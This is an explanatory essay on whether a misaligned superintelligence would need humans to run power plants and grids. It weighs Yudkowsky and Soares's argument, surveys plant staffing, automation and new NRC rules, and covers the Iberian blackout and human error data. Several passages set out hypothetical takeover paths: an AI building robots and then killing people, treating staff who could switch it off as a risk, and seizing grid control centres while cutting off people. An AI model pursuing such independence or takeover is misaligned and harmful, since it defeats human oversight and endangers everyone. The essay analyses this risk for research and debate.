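# Would a superintelligence use humans to run its infrastructure?

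## What is the argument that a superintelligence would not use humans?

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an entry in the online resources to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would not keep people alive to supply its electricity. For a superintelligence building a power plant, they write, humans "will just slow you down". They are responding to the hope, held by some writers on AI risk, that an AI would need people to run its power stations.

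A superintelligence is an AI that is much better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, including engineering and planning. The definition covers only thinking, so a superintelligence could plan every step of replacing a failed transformer and still have no machine on site that can lift one. Infrastructure means the physical systems an AI depends on: power plants, grids, data centres, chip factories, mines and transport. An operator is the person or system that monitors and controls a running plant. The people who repair, supply or build the plant are not operators, although it would eventually stop without them. Automation means that a machine does a task without a person acting at the time. Examples include a relay that cuts an overloaded circuit and an AI agent that balances a grid.

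The hope that a superintelligence would need humans matters mainly if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers or humanity intended. An AI that cared about people would protect them whether or not they helped to run its infrastructure, so only an AI without that concern would need a practical reason to keep them.

### The idea that machines will need people

The idea that machines would rule humans but still need them dates back to at least June 1863, when Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, sent a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* describes machinery as a new kingdom of life that is developing far faster than animals or plants and will one day rule over humans. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and cattle, because they would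 depend on people to feed and repair them, make new machines out of dead ones, and help them reproduce. He compared machines without mankind to the people of Britain without any animals or foreign contact, and wrote that the machines would be "as badly off or even worse".

Butler wavered on how long machines would depend on people. He wrote that the making of new machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he wrote that the dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he admitted that machinery already helped to make machinery. In *Erewhon* (1872) the argument goes further. Machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system", but they recently acquired the germs of a mouth and stomach, and their next advance may be as great. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of such speculation, also ties the kindness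 Butler expected from machines to a stage at which they still rely on people. Butler took little comfort from that prospect, and he ended his letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

The same hope appeared 150 years later in a draft of Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. The draft had a category called "They Will Need Us" for the claim that AI is no great risk because it will always need something that humans have. This claim is stronger than the economic one that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them, since it means that people are irreplaceable. The category had only two sources, one of them Butler, and the published version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015),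 has no such heading in its chapter on reasons for doing nothing.

The idea may have few academic defenders, but it is fairly common in informal debate. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a modern version of the argument. An AI must continue to exist to reach its goals, and it needs electricity, which people supply, so exterminating humanity would be "mass suicide". The author adds that humans can live without AI, and that a rational AI would notice this one-way dependence and cooperate.

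In the comments, one reader pointed out that a system's current support isn't necessarily the only support it could have. Another gave the example of Uber, which needed human drivers to make money but still tried to develop driverless cars. A third described how an AI could stop depending on humans: it persuades people to build a general-purpose robot, uses such robots to maintain itself and generate its power, has them build a factory for more robots, and kills the humans once it no longer needs them. The author answered that robotics will take much longer than progress in software, but agreed that AIs "will reach a point that they no longer require humans". The author then argued from empathy, comparing the AI to a grown child who has no wish to murder its parents. Whether or not this is a good reason for optimism, it has nothing to do with electricity, and it abandons the claim that killing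 humans would always be suicide for the AI.

### The reply, premise by premise

Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute that people are useful today. They write that humans are useful for many things but are the best solution to few of them. With the considerations that other writers usually add, the reply comes to this:

1. The AI has goals, and it needs power, computers and materials to pursue them.
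2. For each task it picks the cheapest means that works reliably.
3. People are slower, more error-prone, costlier and less safe than machines at running infrastructure.
4. Therefore the AI automates its infrastructure and does not use people to run it.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold for every task the infrastructure requires, but some premises have much more support than others.

The premise about goals is based on a wider theory, two parts of which Yudkowsky set out in an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can serve any goal, so a clever AI is not automatically kind. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to similar behaviour, because nearly all of them require resources. Leaving people alive would then mean giving up other uses of the same matter. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically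 nice" but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to say whether he accepted it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that, of the vast number of things an AI could do, very few include building a flourishing human civilisation. This count alone does not make that outcome improbable, because developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. They try to train in particular goals, with imperfect success. How far they succeed is a question about alignment that facts about power plants cannot settle, so the rest of the reply has to assume an indifferent AI and address what it would do.

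Having goals also may not lead an AI to replace people whenever machines would do the job better. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* identifies utility maximisation, in which an agent always acts to get the highest possible score on some measure of outcomes, as the kind of goal-directedness that makes a large class of goals deadly. Such an agent would count any resource held by others as a loss. An AI with goals in a looser sense might not behave this way. If it were satisfied with a steady supply of electricity, it might keep a competent human crew even if a machine could do the job one per cent better, because it would have no use for the improvement. The premise that the AI picks the most efficient means therefore assumes a particular kind of agent. The argument might need only the weaker premise that the AI replaces people when the gain is large.

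The premise about people combines claims from two sources. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans are slow and use more energy than AI minds would. They support the general point with chess and medical diagnosis, where a human partner can make an AI do worse. They don't discuss human error or accidents there. The claims about error and cost come from Sotala and Yampolskiy, who observe that employers automate for reasons of "cost, efficiency and quality". Once a machine does a task about as well as a person, buying and maintaining it may cost less than a salary, and in many cases it also works faster, for longer and with fewer errors. They infer that automating all or nearly all jobs will eventually make economic sense.

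They hedge their claims in ways that the short version of the argument tends to omit. They say machines make fewer errors "in many cases" and that a machine "may" cost less. They also describe another result of automation, in which a machine takes over the hard part of a skilled job and a less skilled person does the rest. In that case, better machines change who works at the plant, but people still work there. Extending the argument from many jobs to nearly all of them depends on AGI, which could learn new tasks without the expensive redesign that narrower systems need. That is reasonable for the thinking part of a job, but it applies to the physical part only if there are machines for the AI to control.

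"Less safe" is the vaguest of the four charges. To a plant engineer, it suggests accidents that wreck equipment or injure people. An AI with no concern for people would count the wrecked equipment but might ignore the injuries. It would also have a worry that an ordinary employer does not, that staff with access to the switchgear could turn it off. Even a crew that never made a mistake would pose that threat, so statistics on human error don't measure this risk.

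### Two meanings of "prefers automated systems"

People sometimes shorten the argument to the claim that a superintelligence would prefer automated systems. This can mean that the AI values automation for its own sake, as some people value handmade furniture, and would automate a power plant even if people ran it better and more cheaply. On this reading, the argument assumes its conclusion, and no evidence about turbines or technicians could count for or against it. There is also no reason to expect this preference in particular. If intelligence can serve any goal, an AI could just as easily prefer plants with human crews.

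The claim that a superintelligence would not use humans can also mean that it would prefer automation because automation costs less and performs better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this way when they tell the reader to ask what the AI wants and how it can get more of it "cheaply and efficiently". This prediction could be true of control rooms but not of pipe repair, or become true only in twenty years, so it needs evidence for each kind of work.

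Yudkowsky and Soares think optimists resist this prediction because they start with a pleasant outcome, in which AIs keep humans around, and then invent reasons why an AI would want it. This is a fair warning, and *The AI apocalypse myth* fits the description rather well, since it turns from electricity to empathy when the first reason weakens. But a claim reached by wishful thinking can still be correct, and testing it requires comparing people with machines at the work itself.

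### A rule for comparing a person with a machine

The comparison has to go task by task, since the same person may be the best choice for one job in a plant and the worst for the next. For a given task, the net value of a person over a year is

net value = value of the work − upkeep − delay − errors − supervision − risk

The AI would keep a person on the task only if this figure exceeds the net value of the best available machine, minus the cost of switching. The machine's value needs the same deductions, because machines also need power and spare parts, break down, and make mistakes that somebody or something has to catch. Human failings therefore don't show that a machine would be better unless the machine's failings are counted too.

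Upkeep is everything it takes to keep a person alive and able to work, whatever the wage. The rule treats it separately because a person can be useful without being worth feeding. Economists use the principle of comparative advantage to show that a party who is worse at everything can still have a task worth doing. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that this alone "doesn't mean you get to eat", because the principle doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on. Butler's comparison with horses therefore looks less comforting. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote an economic historian's remark that Britain's horses could always have stayed in work at some wage after the engine arrived, but that this wage would not have paid for their feed.

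Delay is the value lost while waiting for a person to read the display, decide and walk to the valve. It may be large in a grid emergency and close to nothing in a yearly inspection. The error term is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the damage it does. Supervision covers instructing people and checking their work, and risk covers strikes, sabotage and the possibility that people switch the AI off.

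The cost of switching is different because the AI pays it once and benefits every year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine would do a technician's job for $50,000 a year less, with all other terms included, and that designing and installing it costs $2 million. An AI that discounts future gains at 5 per cent a year values the endless savings at $50,000 ÷ 0.05, or $1 million, and keeps the technician. At 2 per cent, the savings are worth $2.5 million and it installs the machine. An AI that plans far ahead would have a low discount rate, so the cost of switching would keep people in their jobs only where the machine's advantage was small or installation was very expensive. Where the machine's advantage lasts, the technician will often keep the job only temporarily, since installation may become cheaper.

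If no machine can do a task, the alternative to using a person is to leave it undone. Even a slow or clumsy person then keeps the job as long as the work is worth more than the deductions. Butler assumed this about building machines, and *The AI apocalypse myth* assumes it about supplying electricity. The hope is strongest in this situation, and one such task would create a real dependence if everything else relied on it.

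### What the reply does and does not rule out

Yudkowsky and Soares open their entry by stating that "happy, healthy, free people" are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. They then claim that a superintelligence would have almost no problems that "benefit from including humans in the mix". The first claim is much easier to defend than the second. Free people take holidays, have children, change jobs and refuse orders, all of which make them less efficient. An AI that needed human labor could therefore probably get the work done with fewer people under closer control, but it would still be using humans. To show that no humans at all are useful, someone would have to go through the tasks and find a better machine for each.

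Even if an AI needed people to maintain its power plants, it would need only the technicians and whoever feeds, houses and trains them. That might be a large number of people, but it could be far fewer than are alive today. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* similarly objected that the survival of some humans does not rule out a catastrophe, since the survivors might live as slaves or livestock.

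Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether machines could in principle do the work better than humans with whether they can do it yet. The first question depends on the best machines that anyone, or any AI, could build, and the second on the machines that exist and how fast new ones can follow. *The AI apocalypse myth* and its critics in the comments largely agreed about the principle and disagreed about the date. One critic made this point by asking what would happen after thirty years if an automated supply chain took that long. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the end point self-sufficient AI. She describes it as AI systems, joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if a plague killed every human. AI today depends on people for most of this. That dependence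 also gives an AI a motive to end it because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy note, needing human help to make better hardware would limit how quickly machines could design faster machines.

Efficiency at the plant does not determine what would happen to people who were no longer needed. An AI might have no work for people and leave them alone, or it might kill them for reasons unrelated to their work. Usefulness does not determine how people would fare either. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this by changing David Ricardo's textbook example of trade between England and Portugal. In the original, each country owns itself and can refuse to trade. In the altered version, an English dictator conquers Portugal and makes everyone there produce wine or cloth. The dictator still does best by dividing the labour efficiently between the two countries, so the Portuguese have work,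 but whether they are better or worse off for it depends on what the dictator wants.

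## What do people do in power plants today, and what already runs without them?

Most people who work at a power plant never operate its controls. Nuclear plants are the clearest example because they have the largest crews. Each employs 500 to 800 workers, according to *Jobs*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body. Under a US rule from 1983, a plant with one running reactor needs at least four licensed operators on shift. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, also looks for enough licensed staff to fill five rotating shifts, according to its manual for reviewers, *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). Filling four posts on each of five shifts takes 20 people, or about 3 per cent of a workforce of 600. Plants usually license more operators than the minimum, but even with twice as many, more than nine-tenths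 of the staff would have other jobs.

### The jobs in a plant

Control room operators watch temperatures, pressures and power levels, start and stop large equipment, and follow written procedures when an alarm sounds. At a gas plant, one or two people on each shift may do this for the whole site.

Other operators walk through the plant on rounds, reading local gauges, turning valves by hand, and checking for leaks, odd noises and hot bearings that no sensor covers. US rules call them auxiliary operators, and they need no licence. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines them as people who operate components but neither move the reactor's controls nor direct anyone who does.

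Electricians, mechanics, welders and instrument technicians maintain the plant. They test and calibrate equipment on a schedule, replace worn parts and repair whatever breaks. Some of this work requires a shutdown, so crews at nuclear plants do it during refuelling. Every 18 to 24 months, the reactor stops for several weeks while crews replace about a third of the fuel and hundreds of contractors inspect and overhaul the rest of the plant.

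At a coal plant, bulldozer drivers push coal from the stockpile onto conveyors every day. Gas plants get their fuel by pipe, so nobody on site handles it, although people elsewhere drill the wells and maintain the pipeline. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants need no fuel, but someone has to clear branches and rubbish from a dam's water intakes.

Nuclear plants also have armed guards, fire brigades, chemists, radiation protection staff and engineers who judge whether damaged equipment is still fit to use. In an emergency, many of these people take on second roles, such as measuring radiation or advising the authorities on evacuation. Support workers are the largest group in the US nuclear workforce, at 30 to 40 per cent of operational staff, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics. They include radiation specialists, project managers, IT specialists, trainers, buyers and administrators.

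Integrated Operations for Nuclear (ION), a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, looks for savings across all of this work. Remer, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Applying the ION Business Model to a Domestic Nuclear Plant*, compared a working plant's organisation and projects with the programme's leaner model and drew up a five-year plan of "work-reduction opportunities". These included automated planning and scheduling, new training technology and condition-based maintenance, in which sensors track a machine's condition so that technicians service it when it needs attention rather than on fixed dates. The programme also covers the control room, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Integrated Operations for Nuclear* describes its support for a digital upgrade of the safety controls at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. But Remer and colleagues note that engineers have long studied how people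 and technology work together in the control room, and the researchers want to do the same for the rest of the plant.

A superintelligence could go much further than ION with scheduling, purchasing and record-keeping. Repair labor is harder to cut. Condition-based maintenance software can report that a pump bearing is failing, but someone still has to isolate the pump, open it and fit a new bearing.

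### Staff per megawatt

Vinoski and Hiatt (2026) estimate that US nuclear power directly employed about 52,900 people in 2025. Remer and colleagues put US nuclear capacity at roughly 95 gigawatts, so there are about 0.56 workers per megawatt. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Measuring Employment Generated by the Nuclear Power Sector* gives nearly the same ratio, about 600 staff for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The US total averages almost 1,000 people for each of the roughly 55 sites. This is more than the trade body's range, perhaps because the total includes people who work at company headquarters.

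Other plants need far fewer people. The figures below for gas, hydro, wind and solar are rules of thumb for modern plants, and individual sites vary a lot.

| Plant | Permanent staff | Staff per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1,000 MW | 500–800 | about 0.6 |
| Combined-cycle gas, 600 MW | 20–35 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Hydro | none on site at many small dams, 100 or more at the largest | roughly 0.02–0.2 |
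| Wind, 200 MW | 6–12 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Solar, 100 MW | 2–5 | 0.02–0.05 |

The last column overstates the difference between nuclear power and the renewables. A US reactor produces over 90 per cent of its maximum output across a year, a wind farm about a third and a solar farm about a quarter. A nuclear plant therefore needs about twelve times as many workers as a wind farm per megawatt, but only four or five times as many per unit of electricity. The gas figure also understates the human work involved, because it leaves out the people who produce and deliver the gas.

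Nuclear staffing also depends heavily on regulation. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after equipment failures and operator mistakes. *Manning Madness*, a blog post by Devanney that is scornful of the industry's staffing, cites figures from the consultancy Navigant showing that the median plant had 241 staff in the late 1970s, 426 in the early 1980s and 913 in the early 1990s. Navigant attributes the growth to new requirements from the NRC and from the industry's own standards body. The trade journal Power Magazine gives a much higher peak of 1,500 workers or more per unit in the 1970s and 1980s, so the two sources probably count different people. It also reports that the plants ran at about 60 per cent of capacity through much of the 1980s. Today's plants produce more with fewer people than at that peak, so the current figure of about 600 is a poor guide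 to the smallest crew that could keep a reactor running, and an AI that answered to no regulator might manage with far fewer.

### Control that already works without people

The fastest jobs on a power grid are too fast for a person to do. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit on a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the surge and signals a circuit breaker to open. This takes about a tenth of a second or less, so an operator learns of the fault after the breaker has opened.

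A nuclear reactor can similarly shut down, or trip, without an operator. Sensors track its power, pressure, temperature and coolant flow, and if enough of the readings cross a set limit, the protection system releases the control rods. In most US reactors the rods fall into the core under gravity and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

Frequency control takes place over seconds and minutes. North American grids run at 60 cycles per second, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. Governors on the turbines respond within seconds by letting in more steam, gas or water. A central computer then corrects the remaining error by sending new output targets to selected plants every few seconds. If the frequency still falls too far, relays disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the grid.

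Dispatch is slower, happening about every five minutes in most organised US markets. Software calculates the cheapest mix of available plants that can meet demand without overloading a line, and sends each plant its instructions. People mostly supervise this automatic system. They check the results, decide how to handle unusual conditions, approve maintenance shutdowns and coordinate recovery after a blackout.

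Regulation has kept nuclear plants in the United States from being dispatched automatically. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the older rules do not allow load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. French reactors have adjusted their output to the grid's needs for decades, so the obstacle is not technical.

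### Plants with nobody on site

Many plants have no one on site for most of the day. Operators in one control centre may run a string of dams along a river, opening gates and starting turbines remotely. Wind and solar companies watch farms in several states from one room and restart turbines remotely after minor faults. Some small gas plants that run only at peak times also start by remote command. Nearly all substations, which connect power lines and change their voltage, are empty unless a crew is visiting.

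These unattended sites still need people. Remote control lets one person in a control centre run more equipment, and technicians who drive from site to site do the rest of the work. The operator depends on them whenever a fault needs more than a restart.

A power source can run without maintenance visits for much longer if its designers accept a very low output. The two Voyager space probes, launched in 1977, have run for more than 45 years on plutonium generators that nobody could repair. Each probe had under 500 watts at launch, and the supply has fallen every year since. The generators last because they have no moving parts, whereas a power plant has thousands.

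### What the new US reactor rules still ask of people

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. A 1983 rule set fixed minimum numbers for each shift, based on large water-cooled reactors. The commission has since relaxed some staffing requirements for particular designs. It let NuScale, which designs small reactors, drop the dedicated engineering adviser from the shift, partly because the design relied less on operators and gave them ample time to call for help.

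The NRC (2026) went further on 25 March 2026, when it issued Part 53, a new, optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor. An applicant can now propose its own staffing levels and justify them with an analysis of the work, and the NRC decides whether to approve the plan.

Part 53 also creates a class of plant called a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". To qualify under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), a design has to meet five criteria:

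1. It meets the NRC's safety limits in an accident without counting on any human action.
2. The risk assessment reaches the same result for the full range of events that the applicant has to analyse.
3. No function needed for safety depends on a person.
4. The safety features still work after any credible human error, and never need manual operation because equipment has failed.
5. The backup layers of protection require no important human action either.

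Under the fourth criterion, the plant has to survive both what its staff forget to do and what they do wrong, because people can cause accidents as well as remedy them.

These plants can use generally licensed reactor operators, whom the plant's owner trains and examines under NRC-approved programmes. Their duties are mostly administrative. The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), requires them to be able to understand plant data, start a shutdown, send out maintenance staff, carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities.

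The rule does not allow a plant without people, however. Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026), the owner must have enough generally licensed operators to monitor every fuelled reactor continually, and someone must be responsible for the plant at all times. An engineer must be available, possibly off site, in case the operators meet a situation that their procedures and training don't cover. The staffing plan must also cover maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection, fire-fighting, security and emergency response. The new security rules are looser, and an owner may now rely on police or other armed responders from outside the plant, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

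eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) reserves some actions for people with a licence. Only they may move the reactor's controls by hand. One of them must be present to supervise changes to the core, including refuelling, and may have no other duties at the time, unless the reactor is of a type that refuels while running. In an emergency, one of them must approve any step that departs from the plant's licence. Load following is treated differently. The plant may change its output automatically as long as something can refuse an unsafe request, and that can be a licensed person, an automated control system or an automatic protection system. For this task, the rule accepts a machine as a full substitute for an operator.

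In May 2026 the NRC proposed going further with Part 57, a set of rules for microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, notes that the proposal covers remote and autonomous operation and could let one licensed operator oversee several reactors. The proposal, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), provides for sites with no personnel. If such a site used more highly enriched fuel, its owner would have to take a physical inventory at least every six months to confirm that none was missing. An executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. Part 57 was evidently still a proposal in late October, since Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different measure as the first major change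 to reactor regulations finalised under that order.

Even under the proposal for microreactors, operators keep the authority to depart from the licence in an emergency. The NRC does not expect operators to have any safety function in plants that can run without them, but it gives them this authority because it "cannot predict every possible scenario". Regulators want a human on duty today to think about events that the designers missed. This is weak evidence that a superintelligence would want one, since it would be best at unfamiliar problems.

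Designers of a self-reliant nuclear plant have to show that it would not release dangerous amounts of radiation if nobody acted. They don't have to show that it would keep producing electricity, so a plant that shuts itself down at the first fault and stays off would meet the standard. An AI that depended on the plant for power would need it to keep running without people.

### How long plants would run if the staff left

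Suppose every worker at the power plants and grid control centres left at once, while the equipment was running normally, and no AI took their place. Nobody has tested this on a working grid, so the estimates here are based on how plants are built and supplied.

Coal plants would probably stop first. The bunkers that feed the boilers hold enough fuel for several hours to a day or two. Without bulldozer drivers to move more coal from the yard, the bunkers would run empty even if the yard held two months' supply.

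A gas plant could run unattended for days or perhaps weeks if the pipeline kept its pressure. It would stop when a filter clogged, the boiler's supply of purified water ran out, or a faulty sensor triggered a shutdown and nobody was there to investigate and reset it.

A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for many months, and well-maintained US reactors average less than one unplanned automatic shutdown a year each. A reactor might therefore run for weeks or months with no staff if the grid stayed up. If the grid failed, the reactor would shut down automatically but still need cooling, because its fuel continues to produce heat. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts produces about 200 megawatts of heat just after shutdown and around 15 megawatts a day later. Diesel generators start automatically to run the cooling pumps, and US plants typically store about a week of fuel for them.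 Once the diesels stopped, batteries would last for hours, and at many existing plants the core would then overheat and melt. Some newer designs can cool themselves for three days or longer without power or operators.

Hydro plants could keep running for weeks or months, until debris blocked an intake or a bearing lost its cooling. Wind and solar farms would decline slowly as turbines and inverters developed faults one by one. Many solar panels would work for decades, but most solar and wind farms need a live grid to synchronise with, so they would disconnect within seconds if the grid collapsed.

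Without people, the grid as a whole would fail much sooner than its most durable plants. Demand rises every morning and evening, and in many places people still give or confirm the orders that start additional plants. As coal plants ran out of fuel and other units tripped, the grid would use up its automatic reserves and relays would begin to cut off customers. A large grid would probably suffer major blackouts within a day or two, possibly within hours if demand is high. A small grid with plenty of hydropower might last for weeks. After a total blackout, the grid would stay down because recovery depends on crews who start a few plants without outside power and then reconnect the lines section by section.

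The grid would last much longer if an AI took over the control centres when the staff left. It could start plants before the morning peak, reset false trips, and reduce demand by switching off customers it didn't care about. Most of the failures that would bring down an unattended grid in the first few days are control failures, which an AI with access to the right systems could prevent.

Physical failures would then limit how long the plants could run. Suppose each plant needs a hands-on repair once every 90 days on average (an invented figure), and that these failures occur independently and at a constant rate. The share of plants still running after t days would be e^(−t/90), which is 72 per cent after a month, 37 per cent after three months and under 2 per cent after a year. Real plants would fail less evenly, and an AI could extend their lives by running them gently or keeping some in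 reserve. But it could not clear a blocked intake, cut back the trees under a power line or refuel a reactor by sending a command. Nor could it replace a failed transformer, which may weigh hundreds of tonnes. In the mid-2020s, utilities often waited two years or more for a new one. Machines have already largely taken over the control of power systems, and most of the work that still needs people's hands is repairing equipment and supplying fuel and parts.

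## Are human operators slower, more error-prone and less safe?

Machines already do the fastest work on a power grid, and operators mostly supervise them. The argument for replacing the operators too is that they react slowly, make mistakes and cause accidents. The best-documented recent test of their speed is the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

### Speed: the Iberian blackout

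A grid has to keep its voltage within limits as well as its frequency. Operators control voltage with reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Equipment such as shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to high-voltage lines, lowers the voltage by absorbing reactive power. In Spain, operators connected and disconnected these reactors by hand.

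ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The times below come from the panel's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the full 472-page report.

| Time | Event | Seconds after the first large loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain | −57 |
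| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces begin to disconnect (928 MW) | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses | 27 |

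Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and forced more plants off.

A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, and a driver surprised by an obstacle usually takes a second or more to brake. A control room operator also has to work out what is wrong and choose a remedy. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the NRC, assumes that a crew has no chance of diagnosing an unexpected fault within one minute. It estimates the chance of failure at one in ten after ten minutes and one in a thousand after thirty. By that standard, the Spanish operators could not have saved the grid once the Granada transformer tripped. At 12:32 they had connected about 58 per cent of their shunt reactor capacity. They had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier,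 when the voltage was low, and did not have time to reconnect it.

They had more time earlier in the day, when the voltage began to swing noticeably at 10:30. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note by a US research institute, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage control, including six on one reactor in three hours. (Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in the outcome, paid for the research.) EPRI says the software that warns operators of coming trouble typically runs only every 5 to 15 minutes, so its latest results are out of date after a burst of switching. EPRI couldn't establish which of these tools the Spanish control room had. An AI would therefore have needed to analyse the grid faster as well as switch faster.

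The automatic equipment was quick enough, but some of it made matters worse. Automatic disconnection separated Spain and Portugal from the rest of Europe, which suffered no significant disturbance. But the panel found generators whose overvoltage protection disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some that tripped immediately when a short delay would have let a voltage spike pass. The emergency scheme that disconnects customers worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, in which the frequency falls, not for a runaway voltage. Agora Energiewende's *The Iberian Blackout recommendations* notes that disconnecting customers raised the voltage further.

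The same kind of scheme failed again ten weeks later, for a different reason. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), an overloaded line disconnected and part of the Czech grid became an island. The gap between generation and demand there was too large to close by automatically disconnecting customers, and the island collapsed immediately.

Human operators took until the next morning to restore the Iberian grid. Operators in Spain began with power from France and Morocco, then also used black starts, in which a plant starts without any outside supply. Portugal began with black starts at two plants (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). Several attempts in Spain failed, including those in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise these regions from neighbouring ones. Portugal's grid was fully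 restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Telephone systems had failed at power plants and local network companies, some black-start units were hard to start, and solar plants that nobody could control disturbed the small areas where supply had been restored. An AI could have coordinated the work without telephones, but it could not have made a faulty generator start.

The panel's recommendations follow the same division. It wants automatic control of shunt reactors, because switching them by hand was too slow. For restoration, it wants realistic black-start tests and joint training for the companies' staff, both at least every three years.

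### How researchers measure human error

A human error probability is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Swain and Guttmann's handbook set out the best-known method for estimating one, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst divides a job into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and inexperience, allows for one mistake making the next more likely, and combines the results.

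The handbook gives a probability of about 0.003 for misreading an analogue meter, and the same for choosing the wrong switch from a row of switches that differ only in their labels. The probability of skipping a step is 0.001 when the operator ticks off a short checklist, and 0.05 when a written procedure exists but the operator doesn't use it. Data from working plants were scarce, so the authors relied heavily on their own judgement and on evidence from other industrial and military work.

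Small probabilities add up over a shift. Suppose an operator carries out 50 actions, each with an error probability of 0.003, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^50 ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent.

If a colleague or an alarm catches nine errors in ten before they do harm, the probability of an uncaught error is 0.0003 per action, and the chance of at least one in a shift falls to about 1.5 per cent. A plant with two shifts a day would still have about 11 uncaught errors a year. Most would be harmless, because the count includes minor errors such as opening the wrong cabinet.

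The calculation assumes that the colleague checks independently, but two people who trained together and are looking at the same misleading gauge may both get it wrong. When a check depends heavily on the first person's work, THERP's formula raises the probability of missing an error from N to (1 + N)/2, so a colleague who would miss 10 per cent of errors when working independently misses 55 per cent. The chance of an uncaught error in the shift then rises from 1.5 to about 8 per cent.

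More recent research replaces some of the handbook's judgements with counts from simulators, where researchers can record every action and so calculate error rates. The NRC's SACADA database records how crews perform in simulator training, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed a similar system called HuREX. Error rates for simple actions in this kind of data are broadly between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, which is close to the handbook's figures.

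Diagnosis is much less predictable. At a simulator in Halden, Norway, 14 crews had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. In the ordinary version, one crew took longer than the time allowed. In a harder version, where a second fault hid the usual signs of the leak, seven did. A crew's probability of error can therefore rise from 7 to 50 per cent depending on what its screens show, so a single figure for "human error" is of little use. Simulator crews also know that something is about to go wrong, unlike a crew on an uneventful night shift.

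### Data centres and grid protection

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, publishes a yearly analysis of outages. The 2025 edition found that people played a direct or indirect part in 66 to 80 per cent of serious incidents, as reported in ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages*. Staff failing to follow procedures is still the leading cause of outages related to human error, and unclear or inconsistent procedures are also common causes (Uptime Institute, 2026). *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Uptime Institute, 2026) finds that the number of outages per site has probably fallen for five years in a row, although the decline has slowed recently. If other causes are disappearing faster than human error, people could be making fewer errors each year and still be involved in most of the remaining incidents.

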